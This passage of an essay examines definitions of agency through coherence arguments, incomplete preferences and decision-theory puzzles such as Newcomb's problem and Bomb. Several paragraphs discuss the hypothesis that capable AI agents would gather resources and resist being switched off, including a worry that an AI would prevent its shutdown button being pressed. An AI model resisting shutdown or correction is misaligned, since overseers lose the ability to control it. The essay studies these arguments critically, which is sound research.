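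Jørgensen and colleagues also rule out a trivial kind of agency. If any goal is allowed, everything in a causal model is an agent, since it can have a goal that values all outcomes equally. They observe that such a goal leads to no false predictions but no informative ones either, much as Dennett said of the lectern. They therefore require that an agent's behaviour differ between at least two sets of circumstances. This excludes the lectern but not a road that becomes slippery in the cold. The road's behaviour changes with its circumstances and still fits a goal that values all outcomes equally, so the definition would have to exclude such goals too.

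Without such limits, relativity can protect a definition from any counterexample. If the definition includes something it shouldn't, such as a rock in a pipe, a defender can say that the rock is an agent only under an unhelpful description. If it leaves out something it should include, the defender can add the designers or the training process. Kenton and colleagues' test depends on how a system would adapt if it were suitably informed, so a defender can also say that any system that fails to adapt wasn't properly informed. For the mouse, they prevent this by specifying repeated trials. Other systems need an equally definite procedure, chosen before anyone sees the result.

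The question someone wants to answer can often settle the choice of description. A householder whose new cooler is making the living room too cold needs to know what the thermostat will do on its own, so the designers' intentions are irrelevant. A heating company that wants to know how next year's thermostats will work should include the designers in its description. Similarly, we have to consider a trained program as it now is to predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation, but we have to include the training to predict what retraining will produce. In each case there is a fact about what will happen, and a description that predicts it badly is a poor one, even if it fits a favoured definition of agency well.

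## Agents as utility maximizers, and agents with incomplete preferences

Economists, and many AI researchers after them, describe a rational agent as one that maximizes expected utility. A theorem supports this definition, so given a counterexample, one can look for the step in the argument that it breaks.

### The theorem and the argument built on it

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved the theorem in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. One can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

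- **Completeness:** Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- **Continuity:** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

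The axioms make it possible to measure utility. Suppose the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a third outcome and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the best and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the third outcome has a utility of 0.7. Once every outcome has a utility, the agent always prefers the lottery with the highest average utility.

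The idea of losing something comes from money-pump arguments, not from the theorem. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. A trader can charge them a penny each time to swap their apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple. The person then has an apple again and three fewer pennies.

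AI safety researchers combined the theorem with such examples into what they call a coherence argument. According to this argument, a capable agent won't accept a sure loss, so it will satisfy the axioms and can therefore be described as maximizing expected utility. Many of them inferred from this that such an agent would gather resources and resist being switched off.

Economists and philosophers already had doubts about money pumps. *On money pumps* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2001) showed that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic* (Levy, 2014) discusses a longstanding objection that people can escape exploitation without correcting the irrational preference. The fruit buyer, for example, might see where the trades are leading and refuse the first one.

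### The robot that only twitches

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, raised a different problem. Take any policy at all, and let h be the history of everything that has happened so far. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy earns the full score at every step, so it maximizes U. Shah's example is a robot that only twitches, which is a perfect utility maximizer even though it isn't trying to achieve anything in the ordinary sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, extends the point to every object in the universe because, as with the liver, we can credit any object with the goal of having exactly the effects it has. *AGI safety from first principles* concludes that the framework does not constrain what we should expect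 of powerful AI systems.

Shah's formula needs a small correction. Suppose the robot's battery lasts for 100 twitches, and the robot could skip one twitch to plug itself in. It would lose one point and gain another 100, so twitching until the battery dies would not be optimal. A researcher who helped devise an earlier version of the construction pointed out that the utility must stay at zero after the first departure from the policy. Plugging in then forfeits every later point, so the robot maximizes utility by twitching until the battery dies.

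The correction also addresses readers' worry that a robot whose goal is to twitch might seize resources to keep itself running. A robot designed to maximize its twitches might do so. But the motors of Shah's robot are connected to a random number generator, so it will not protect its battery, whatever utility function we use to describe its behavior.

### What the utility function may depend on

The obvious repair is to restrict the utility function to states of the world, leaving out how they came about. Suppose the robot's arm is either up or down, and each second the robot can move the arm or hold it still, but always moves it. If only the arm's final position counts, moving it down in the last second is optimal only if down is at least as good as up, and moving it up is optimal only if up is at least as good as down. The robot therefore maximizes only functions that value both positions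 equally, and we can exclude such functions as trivial.

This makes the definition informative, but it wrongly excludes some agents. People care about how things happen, for example when they keep a promise that no longer benefits anyone. In May 2026, a critic of the coherence argument gave another example, a program that copies a profit-maximizing trader but makes no trade when the trader would break the law. The program's utility function concerns its actions as well as its profits, but obeying the law would be a strange reason to deny that it is an agent.

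The money-pump argument provides a source for the restriction other than the wish to exclude the robot. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not, because it works equally well whether the outcomes are states or histories. In the money pump, the fruit buyer has lost three pennies for nothing only if an apple at the end is the same outcome as an apple at the start. If they enjoyed having a cherry and then a banana along the way, three pennies may have been a fair price. The argument therefore assumes that the agent cares about what it ends up with, and stating this assumption is lemma-incorporation.

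Once stated, the assumption needs its own defence. Yudkowsky has recently replied that Shah's objection misses how the argument works. He argues that training grades an AI system on later outcomes and so weeds out strategies that go round in circles, as evolution does in animals. One respondent welcomed this as a reason to expect systems that care about outcomes, but pointed out that it is a prediction about how developers will train them and does not follow from coherence.

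The respondent imagined a class of teenagers playing a mock stock market. They don't care how much pretend money they finish with, but they badly want the prices to show funny numbers such as 69 or 666, so they pass up easy profits. Another participant objected that these teenagers would soon run out of money, and that consistent traders would then dominate the market. That may be so, but the teenagers would drop out because the market rewards money, not because their preferences are inconsistent.

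Selection can also support a weaker conclusion. AI Impacts argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without excluding any. Its companion piece, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, adds that processes which make a system more coherent rarely produce one that just twitches. This is plausible, but one critic replied that the argument needs something other than a stronger case for coherence. If every system already maximizes some utility function, we still need an account of what distinguishes the goal-directed ones. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, similarly suggests that finding out which goals, if any, a system is likely to develop may sometimes matter more than modelling how it decides.

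Another repair limits the complexity of the utility function, like the simplicity requirements on goals that people proposed in response to the liver counterexample. This rules out random twitching, because a function that rewards exactly those twitches has to list them, but it doesn't rule out a robot that twitches once a second. Shah's construction adds only a fixed amount to the length of the policy's own program, so any simple policy maximizes a fairly simple function. Shah instead objected that anyone who starts by assuming the system cares about something simple has already assumed that it is goal-directed.

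*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* makes the more modest proposal that if it is a good idea for you to model something as a utility maximizer, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you. This excludes the regular twitcher, since "it twitches once a second" predicts everything that the utility function does. But this is Dennett's criterion again, and it uses predictive usefulness to pick out goal-directed behaviour, which the axioms were supposed to do.

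### The egg and the wedding album

The definition of agents as utility maximizers wrongly counts the robot as an agent. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley describes an agent that avoids sure losses without maximizing expected utility.

Thornley examined the theorems cited for the coherence argument and found that none proves it. Dutch book arguments, for example, concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The Complete Class Theorem links policies that no other policy dominates to expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

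Completeness is a real constraint on preferences, though it can look trivial because an agent that has to choose will choose something. The axiom allows one way of having no preference, indifference, but rules out another, which Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album cannot choose between them, and may still be unable to choose when a dollar comes with the egg.

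Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A. Someone offers it B in exchange for A, and then A− in exchange for B. Neither swap goes against its preferences, so it may accept both and end up with A− when it could have kept A.

An agent with these preferences can incur the loss but doesn't have to. Thornley prevents it with a rule that the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After trading A for B, the agent may not take A−, so it keeps B, which is not worse than A.

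| Options | Already turned down | What the agent may choose |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | Nothing | Either |
| B or A− | A | Only B |
| B or A− | Nothing | Either |
| A or A− | Nothing | Only A |

A critic asked how adopting this rule differs from coming to prefer B to A−. An agent that preferred B to A− would choose B in both of the middle rows, whereas Thornley's agent has to choose B only if it has already turned down A. Its preferences are still incomplete, so no utility function over A, A− and B represents them.

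The rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can work out what it would do later. Such an agent gives up A only if the next stage includes an option that is not worse than A, which the rule permits. The agent never prefers a forbidden option to a permitted one, because a forbidden option is worse than A, and anything worse than that option is also worse than A and therefore forbidden too. If the agent doesn't know which trades are coming, Thornley attributes any loss to its ignorance rather than its preferences.

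In Lakatos's terms, this counterexample is both global and local. It refutes the claim that agents that avoid sure losses maximize expected utility, and it refutes one step in the argument for that claim, that agents need complete preferences to avoid such losses. The theorem still holds because it assumes completeness, a condition the coherence argument left out.

One response is therefore to restore the completeness assumption and claim only that agents with complete preferences must maximize expected utility to avoid sure losses. This is lemma-incorporation, but it does not turn the claim into a theorem. The claim still depends on money-pump arguments for the other three axioms, such as those in Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book on the subject, and those arguments rest on substantive assumptions. We also can't assume that rational agents have complete preferences. *Incomplete preferences and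 rational framing effects* (2022) calls the completeness axiom "normatively dubious".

A defender might instead define utility over histories again. If every history in which the agent follows Thornley's rule has utility 1 and all others have utility 0, the agent maximizes expected utility. But the same construction made the twitching robot a maximizer, so counting histories makes the claim true of both and uninformative about either. Counting only final holdings excludes the robot, but Thornley's agent then refutes the claim.

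### Markets and committees

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, had argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that incomplete preferences are common in real systems. For example, suppose a committee orders pizza and changes its order only if everyone agrees. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. The committee keeps whichever of the two it has, so nobody can take its money through a cycle of trades, but no utility function over toppings describes what it does.

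Wentworth showed that any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options match those of some committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. A committee of one is an ordinary utility maximizer, so this result covers both the standard case and the exceptions, as Zeta's formula does for polyhedra. Wentworth left choices under uncertainty as an open problem, but Nau had already proved a related theorem in *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006). It shows that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms gives preferences represented by a set of expected utilities rather than a single one.

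Wentworth's main example was a financial market. Which trades a market accepts depends on who holds the wealth, which outsiders can't see from the prices. Suppose Alice cares more about peppers and Bob more about mushrooms, and the price is three peppers for one mushroom. Someone offers the market 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. The market accepts if Alice owns nearly everything but refuses if Bob does, even though the price is the same in both cases.

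Nate Soares, who has written with Yudkowsky on the dangers of AI, disputed this in conversations that he later wrote up as a dialogue. He agreed that being impossible to exploit doesn't give a system a utility function. It must also never pass up a sure gain, and he expected capable agents to meet that standard too. Suppose the market can make two trades:

- Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms.
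- Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms.

Alice vetoes one trade and Bob vetoes the other. If they accept both, Alice gains two peppers overall and Bob breaks even, so if she then gives him a pepper, each has gained one. Soares thought that sufficiently capable traders would find an arrangement like this. Even if they couldn't make side payments, they could agree in advance to accept whichever of two lopsided trades came along, as long as each of them stood to gain on average.

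Soares also held that the market's preferences are about who gets what, not about total quantities. That is reasonable for a market, but it widens the set of outcomes, whereas defenders of the definition had to narrow the set to deal with the robot. Anyone who claims that capable agents maximize utility therefore has to give a reason, in each case, for choosing one set of outcomes over another.

Wentworth replied that the pancreas and the thalamus would not start making side deals over the body's energy supply. Soares accepted this as a description of many existing systems, but he said it was no coincidence that artificial intelligence threatens humanity and pancreases don't, and he thought Wentworth's point had little bearing on AI.

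### Will such agents complete their preferences?

Soares persuaded Wentworth. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them. Their example is another pair of people who share a pizza and can each veto a change.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
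| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John refuses to trade mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to trade anchovy for pepperoni. So they sign a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto on the first trade with some probability, and David gives up his on the second with another. They set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. If the contract moves 10 per cent of cases from mushroom to anchovy and 10 per cent from anchovy to pepperoni, the net effect is to turn mushroom into pepperoni in 10 per cent of cases, and each gains 0.1 on average.

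Wentworth and Lorell accept the counterexample but predict that it won't last. Unlike monster-barring, their response includes a new argument for the step that the counterexample broke. They list several weaknesses in this argument. For instance, it requires John and David to expect the same offers, and it assumes that they plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

Thornley focused on the second weakness. If the pair can see that anchovy will lead to an offer of pepperoni, they can accept the anchovy for that reason and need no contract. If they can't see it, they won't know they missed anything, so they have no reason to change their preferences. The argument then applies only where the foresight comes from outside the agent, such as from a designer or a training process.

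Even a designer may gain nothing by completing the preferences. Suppose a short-sighted agent chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. There is an even chance that choosing B would have led to an offer of A+, an improved A, and an even chance that choosing A would have led to an improved B. The agent misses a sure gain with probability

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

whatever p is. Making it always choose A, or always B, changes nothing. The designer needs to know that one of the two situations is more likely. For AI systems shaped by training that may often be true, so Thornley's reply weakens the prediction without refuting it.

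Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) strengthens the case for stable gaps. Under Petersen's rule, an agent picks any plan still open to it that is acceptable now and was not strictly beaten earlier by another plan that is still open. He proves that agents who follow this rule neither accept sure losses nor forgo sure gains, even under uncertainty. He then asks whether the rule gradually completes their preferences, which he calls trammelling. When an agent discovers options it had never considered, some gaps can close in practice. But if the options fall into separate groups, with every comparison possible within a group and none between groups, the choice always remains arbitrary among at least as many options as there are groups.

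Wentworth objected that this defines the problem away. Once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete, so under the rule all the trammelling happens at the start. Petersen answers with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. When it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it was free to go to the water, and its choice doesn't show that it prefers hay.

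The mule example is a good reply to the claim that agents must have complete preferences. It is less reassuring for the use Thornley had in mind, an AI system that has no preference about whether someone presses its shutdown button and so has no reason to interfere. The operators of such a system care about what it does after it picks a plan, and Wentworth feared that it would arbitrarily pick one in which nobody presses the button, and then stop anyone from pressing it.

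### Denying the gap, or the agent

Some defenders of the definition reject the counterexample itself. One critic said that Thornley might as well point to a rock, which isn't coherent and can't suffer a loss by its own standards because it has no preferences. On this view, a system with gaps in its preferences lies somewhere between a rock and an agent. This is monster-barring, and it excludes too much. Most people could not say whether they would rather have the egg or the album, and even fewer could say how many dollars would settle the choice. The definition would therefore count people as only partly agents, although they are the clearest examples of agents.

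Others deny that preferences have any gaps. In a reply to a defender of incomplete preferences, one reader argued that if two options are exactly equal in value, any improvement to one must make it better than the other, though a tiny improvement, such as a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of a dollar, may make no practical difference. On this view, an apparent gap is a pair of options that are only roughly equal. This is monster-adjustment, because it assumes a ranking we can't observe, much as Matthiessen drew hidden edges on the crested cube. But the agent does notice the dollar, since it reliably prefers A to A−. To explain why the same dollar never tips the choice between egg and album, someone who holds this view has to add that comparisons between different kinds of thing are less precise.

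Another of Petersen's critics made a more promising argument, which leaves the concept of an agent unchanged. The critic argued that anyone who can build a capable agent with incomplete preferences can just as easily build one with complete preferences, which needs no special rule and will often be simpler. That would give engineers a reason to favour complete preferences and make training more likely to produce them, even though agents can do without them. Because the argument is about which systems are easier to produce, a capable system whose preferences stayed incomplete through ordinary training would count against it.

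## Decision theories and the exclusion of unfair problems

To maximize expected utility, an agent has to work out the probable outcomes of each option. Decision theorists disagree about how to do this when someone has already predicted the agent's choice, and each side holds that its own method is the rational one. The counterexamples to a theory are problems in which people who follow it end up worse off than people who don't.

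### Newcomb's problem and three theories

Robert Nozick published the best-known of these problems, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares use the usual payoffs in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). A transparent box, A, holds $1,000, and an opaque box, B, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box B. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time puts the million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will leave box A behind.

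Evidential decision theory recommends whichever choice would be the best news. An agent who learned that she was going to take only box B could be 99 per cent sure that it was full, so the two choices are worth

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- two boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory values a choice only by its effects. The agent's choice cannot change what is already in box B. If box B is full with probability q, taking it alone is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. The theory therefore recommends taking both.

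Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure and selects the output that would have the best results. In Newcomb's problem, an accurate predictor has a model of the agent's procedure, so the same output determines both the prediction and the choice. The theory therefore recommends taking only box B.

Functional decision theory differs from evidential decision theory in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. Standard evidential theory advises against smoking, because deciding to smoke would be evidence of having the lesion. Causal and functional theory both recommend smoking. The lesion doesn't model anyone's decisions, so deciding differently wouldn't change whether a person has it.

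### A predictor who rewards irrationality

People who take one box usually leave with a million, and those who take two usually leave with a thousand. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who defended causal decision theory in 1978, replied that if a good predictor rewards irrational choices, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". David Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), arguing that two-boxers never had a choice about the million because, by the time they chose, there was no million for them to take.

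According to this reply, the winnings aren't evidence of who chose rationally, so Newcomb's problem can't be used to test decision theories. The problem still counts as a real decision, and causal theory still gives advice about it.

One-boxers would have to accept the reply if a predictor could reward irrationality on any account of rationality. To test this, Lewis imagined a predictor who announces that the million will go to whoever makes the choice that is irrational under evidential theory. If that choice is taking one box, then taking one box is excellent evidence of a million, which makes it rational by evidential standards. The same happens if the choice is taking both boxes, so the policy contradicts itself. A predictor can reward choices that are irrational under causal theory, but cannot openly reward those that are irrational under evidential theory. Lewis concluded that the dispute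 was a standoff, in which each side could consistently keep its view of what can be concluded from the money.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can reward a bad theory. Their example is the rule of always choosing the alphabetically first option. The rule would do very well if a predictor paid exactly those who follow it, but we already know it gives bad advice nearly everywhere else. We have no such evidence against one-boxing, they argue, so calling it irrational assumes what is in dispute. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, adds that the predictor rewards one-boxing, not irrationality as such. Greene thinks causal theorists should just accept that rational people end up poorer in Newcomb's problem.

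### What makes a problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares exclude problems too. They grant that no theory can beat all others everywhere, since one can always invent a problem that punishes its users. Their claim is that functional theory does at least as well as its rivals on "fair" problems, which meet two conditions:

- The agent has accurate beliefs.
- "[T]he outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand."

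A problem would be unfair if a predictor scanned people's brains and punished anyone who followed causal decision theory, because someone else could make the same choice for other reasons and go unpunished. Yudkowsky and Soares consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasons.

A good argument for the first of these verdicts doesn't depend on functional theory. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, an essay that draws on Derek Parfit, describes a demon who tortures anyone above a minimal level of rationality. Rational people do badly in this case on any account of rationality, so it can't help us choose between accounts.

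The verdict on Newcomb's problem is less secure because it relies on what "depends" means. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, for reasons he gives in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He says causal theorists will call Newcomb's problem unfair, since the outcome depends partly on what is in box B, which the agent can't control. If "depends" means that the choice is evidence about the outcome, evidential theory will often do best. Schwarz can see a sense of the word in which functional theory does best in many fair problems, but he considers that sense "tailored to FDT".

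The word "only" also causes trouble. In the smoking lesion problem, whether a smoker gets cancer depends on the lesion, so the condition, read literally, excludes a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares use against evidential theory. To keep the problem, they have to let outcomes depend on background facts that the agent doesn't control, and a causal theorist can then say that the contents of box B are another such fact. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the contents reflect the agent's decision procedure and the lesion doesn't, but the dispute between functional and causal theory is over whether that difference matters.

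The distinction is also hard to draw. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) imagines a predictor who bases her predictions on nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She doesn't model anyone's procedure, so functional decision theory should treat her like the lesion and recommend taking both boxes. Yet one-boxers still tend to be richer, which was the original argument for one-boxing.

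### A problem that any theory loses

Yudkowsky and Soares mention another difficulty in a footnote. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, their agent that follows functional decision theory, and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while others may win. The punishment depends only on what people do, so the problem appears to be fair by the stated definition, although it seems rigged against her. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing Fiona's result with how a causal agent would do against a copy of itself. They admit they have no general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

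In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) gives a recipe for building such a problem against any theory. The agent can take either a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The opaque box is empty if the theory under test permits taking it, and otherwise holds $2,000. The agent knows all this.

Suppose the theory under test is functional decision theory, which Fiona follows. She reasons that if her theory recommended the opaque box, it would be empty, so she takes the $1,000. This means her theory forbids taking the opaque box, so the box holds $2,000. An agent who follows causal decision theory and works this out takes the opaque box and gets twice as much. Whoever fills the boxes doesn't need to know which theory the agent follows, and every agent finds the same contents.

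One defense of functional decision theory is that its advice was still right, because its followers could never have had the $2,000. Skalse finds this sort of reply plausible but not free of problems. Lewis said something very similar about the million. Each side claims that the money its followers missed was never available to them, and uses its own theory to judge what was available.

Skalse considers a second reply, that followers of different theories don't face the same problem here because they have different beliefs. Fiona expects the opaque box to be empty if she takes it, and the causal agent doesn't, so neither theory has done worse than the other on the same problem. But if agents know which theory they follow, one-boxers and two-boxers also face different problems in Newcomb's case, because one-boxers are confident that box B is full and two-boxers are confident that it is empty.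 The reply would protect functional theory from Skalse's problem, but it would also rule out the comparison that made the theory attractive.

### The bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill's main counterexample has two open boxes, Left and Right. Taking Right costs $100. Long ago, a predictor ran a simulation of you to see which box you would take. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left. If she predicted Left, she put nothing in it. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, and you can see the bomb. If you take Left, you will burn to death. You are alone in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

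Causal and evidential theory both recommend paying the $100. According to MacAskill, functional theory recommends Left. If your procedure's output were Left, the simulation would almost certainly have produced Left too, and there would be no bomb. Always taking Left carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of death, and always taking Right costs $100. Left is therefore better unless dying is worse than losing

$100 / 10⁻²⁴ = $10²⁶

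MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires anyone who knows exactly what each option will bring to choose the best one.

The fairness condition does not exclude Bomb unless it also excludes Newcomb's problem, because both use a predictor who responds to what the agent does and occasionally errs. Defenders of functional decision theory have generally accepted its verdict on Bomb rather than exclude the case. Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted a similar verdict in a milder case, where a blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens damage of $1,000,000, but only if she predicts that her victim will pay. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of those who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. That is less than $1,000, so Fiona, the agent who follows functional decision theory, refuses even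 after she receives the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake.

One defender compared objections to Bomb to a gambler's complaint, after losing a bet at a trillion trillion to one, that placing it was irrational. But the gambler can no longer withdraw the bet, whereas the person facing the bomb can still take Right.

Abram Demski offered a more general defence in reply to MacAskill. He argued that anyone who states a decision problem should be able to say how agents get into it, and that we should judge a policy by its average result over everything that could happen, using the probabilities from before the agent saw anything. MacAskill objected that someone who used to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since found that they like hummus better, should not order avocado on the basis of their earlier beliefs. Demski answered that the best policy is to order whichever you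 turn out to like, so his standard gives the right answer in this case.

That deals with the sandwiches, but Bomb also satisfies Demski's requirement. If a trillion trillion people who always take Left went through the procedure, about one of them would find the bomb. Demski's standard averages over all of these people, and MacAskill asks why the one who can see the bomb should care about that average.

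Another of MacAskill's readers noticed that the case doesn't specify what the simulated person sees. If the simulation contained no note, you could adopt a policy of taking Left when there is no note and Right when a note warns you of a bomb. The predictor would then almost always leave Left empty, and when she made a rare mistake, you would pay $100 and survive. Functional theory would recommend that policy, so it would agree with MacAskill that you should take Right after reading the note. He can restore the counterexample by stipulating that the simulated person reads the same note.

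### Blackmail, fathers and Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz raises a blackmail case in which a single payment of $1 prevents ruin and the victim is certain that nothing similar will happen again. He thinks not paying would be insane, but concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

His more unusual Procreation case concerns someone deciding whether to have a child. Having one would make them miserable, but they would rather live miserably than not exist. They have reason to think their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. The theory recommends having a child, because if it recommended staying childless, they would probably never have been born. Someone in the same position who follows causal decision theory has no child and a much better life.

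Yudkowsky and Soares can't easily exclude this case because the outcome also depends on the father's choice. The father's and child's choices come from the same procedure, and Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this kind of link in Newcomb's problem. One of Schwarz's readers argued that the case is impossible if the match between generations is perfect, and Schwarz replied that he had meant only a probable match. A better reply is that the causal agent does well only because the father followed functional theory. If the father had followed causal theory, that agent would probably not exist. As with Fiona's copy, the result depends on whether we change the father's theory along with the child's.

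In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), Schwarz adds a problem called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as in Newcomb's problem, but a demon puts the million in the opaque box if she predicts that the agent would take both boxes in the *original* problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem. People who would take one box in the original leave with $1,000, and those who would take two leave with $1,001,000.

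The fairness condition excludes Newcomb's Revenge because the payoff depends on a choice in a different dilemma. Schwarz sees no relevant difference between this and Newcomb's problem, since the demon rewards a disposition in both. But in Newcomb's problem the agent can get the million by choosing differently in the problem she faces, and in Newcomb's Revenge she cannot. This defence of the condition, however, again counts the million as something she can get by choosing differently, which causal theorists deny.

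The fairness condition is not monster-barring when it excludes problems that punish people for the theory they follow. Any theory can lose on such problems, and the reason for excluding them applies equally to every theory. The condition is closer to monster-barring when someone cites functional theory's success on fair problems as evidence for the theory, because the argument then requires a sense of "depends" that makes Newcomb's problem fair. Causal theorists make the opposite move when they dismiss the winnings in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have not formalized fairness, and they don't use it to escape verdicts that most people find bizarre.

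### Arguments that could fix the line

Asking what causal agents would want by their own standards is one way to avoid assuming the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a causal agent two binding commitments in advance: to take one box in Newcomb's problem and not to smoke in the lesion problem. The agent accepts the first, because committing will cause the predictor to fill the box, and refuses the second, because committing will not prevent the lesion from causing cancer. This distinguishes the two problems without using functional theory.

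Causal decision theory draws the line between fair and unfair problems in a different place from where Yudkowsky and Soares want it. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) show that a causal agent able to rewrite itself would prepare only for predictions made after the rewriting. Suppose a researcher already has the agent's original code and may use it to decide whether to demand $100 million, under threat of $150 million in damage. The agent sees no point in rewriting itself to refuse, because nothing it does now can affect the code the researcher holds. Soares and Fallenstein regard this as a defect in causal theory, but a causal theorist can regard it as the correct place for the line. That would exclude the usual version of Newcomb's problem as unfair, because the prediction has already been made.

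Greene treats a decision problem as an experiment and asks what the experimenter varies. If the experimenter varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. If the experimenter varies the theory that agents follow and lets the predictor respond, theories that recommend taking one box do far better. In the lesion problem, neither change affects who gets cancer, so smoking is better either way. Greene can therefore distinguish the lesion problem from the predictor problem using ordinary cause and effect, without supposing that a fixed procedure gives an output it doesn't give.

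Greene favours varying the theory because, once people have the same abilities, beliefs and luck, it would be odd if being rational held some of them back. This argument is about what rationality is for and doesn't rest on a verdict about Newcomb's problem. But Lewis would reject its premise, since he thought rationality does hold people back when someone reserves the riches for the irrational. Greene also requires that rewards not refer to the theory an agent uses. Skalse's boxes meet that requirement, so excluding them takes a further condition.

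Another possibility is to weight problems by how often agents will face them. Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem with probability p and Newcomb's Revenge with probability r, and the predictions are always right. The average winnings are

- disposed to take one box in Newcomb's problem: $1,000,000p + $1,000r
- disposed to take two: $1,000p + $1,001,000r

One-boxers do better if r is less than 0.999p, which is roughly when Newcomb's problem is the more common of the two. One of Schwarz's readers argued that Newcomb's problem is more common, because people constantly decide whether to trust others by judging what those others would do, while vengeful demons are rare. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, notes that a world larger than the agent may contain copies of it. Schwarz replied to the reader that people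 also care about fairness, integrity and each other, so causal decision theory will often favor cooperation anyway.

Neither side's theory determines these frequencies, so they could be used to decide which kind of agent to build, but not which act is rational. MacAskill points out that a causal theorist can recommend becoming someone who cooperates and still hold that each act of cooperation is a mistake. He thinks the best procedure for a real agent would be a messy set of rules of thumb.

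This point is still disputed. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) compares the predictor to someone who works out in advance what a calculator will show for 34 + 42. The person and the calculator both rely on addition, and the essay concludes that if the predictor and agent are linked in this way, the agent must take one box. A causal theorist can accept the link but deny that it bears on what to do. In June 2026, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argued that functional decision theory is still underspecified and that its verdicts are implausible. Within days, a published decision theorist responded by sketching a "pragmatic" version meant to avoid MacAskill's and Schwarz's objections.

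Another proposal from July 2026 recommends the same actions as functional theory but does not present them as a theory of rational choice. It attributes refusing blackmail and taking Left in Bomb to a separate consideration, something like cooperating with one's past self. Its supporters no longer need a class of fair problems on which to beat causal theory, but they must explain why anyone should cooperate with a past self when doing so means burning to death.

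## When a repair refines a concept and when it protects a formalism

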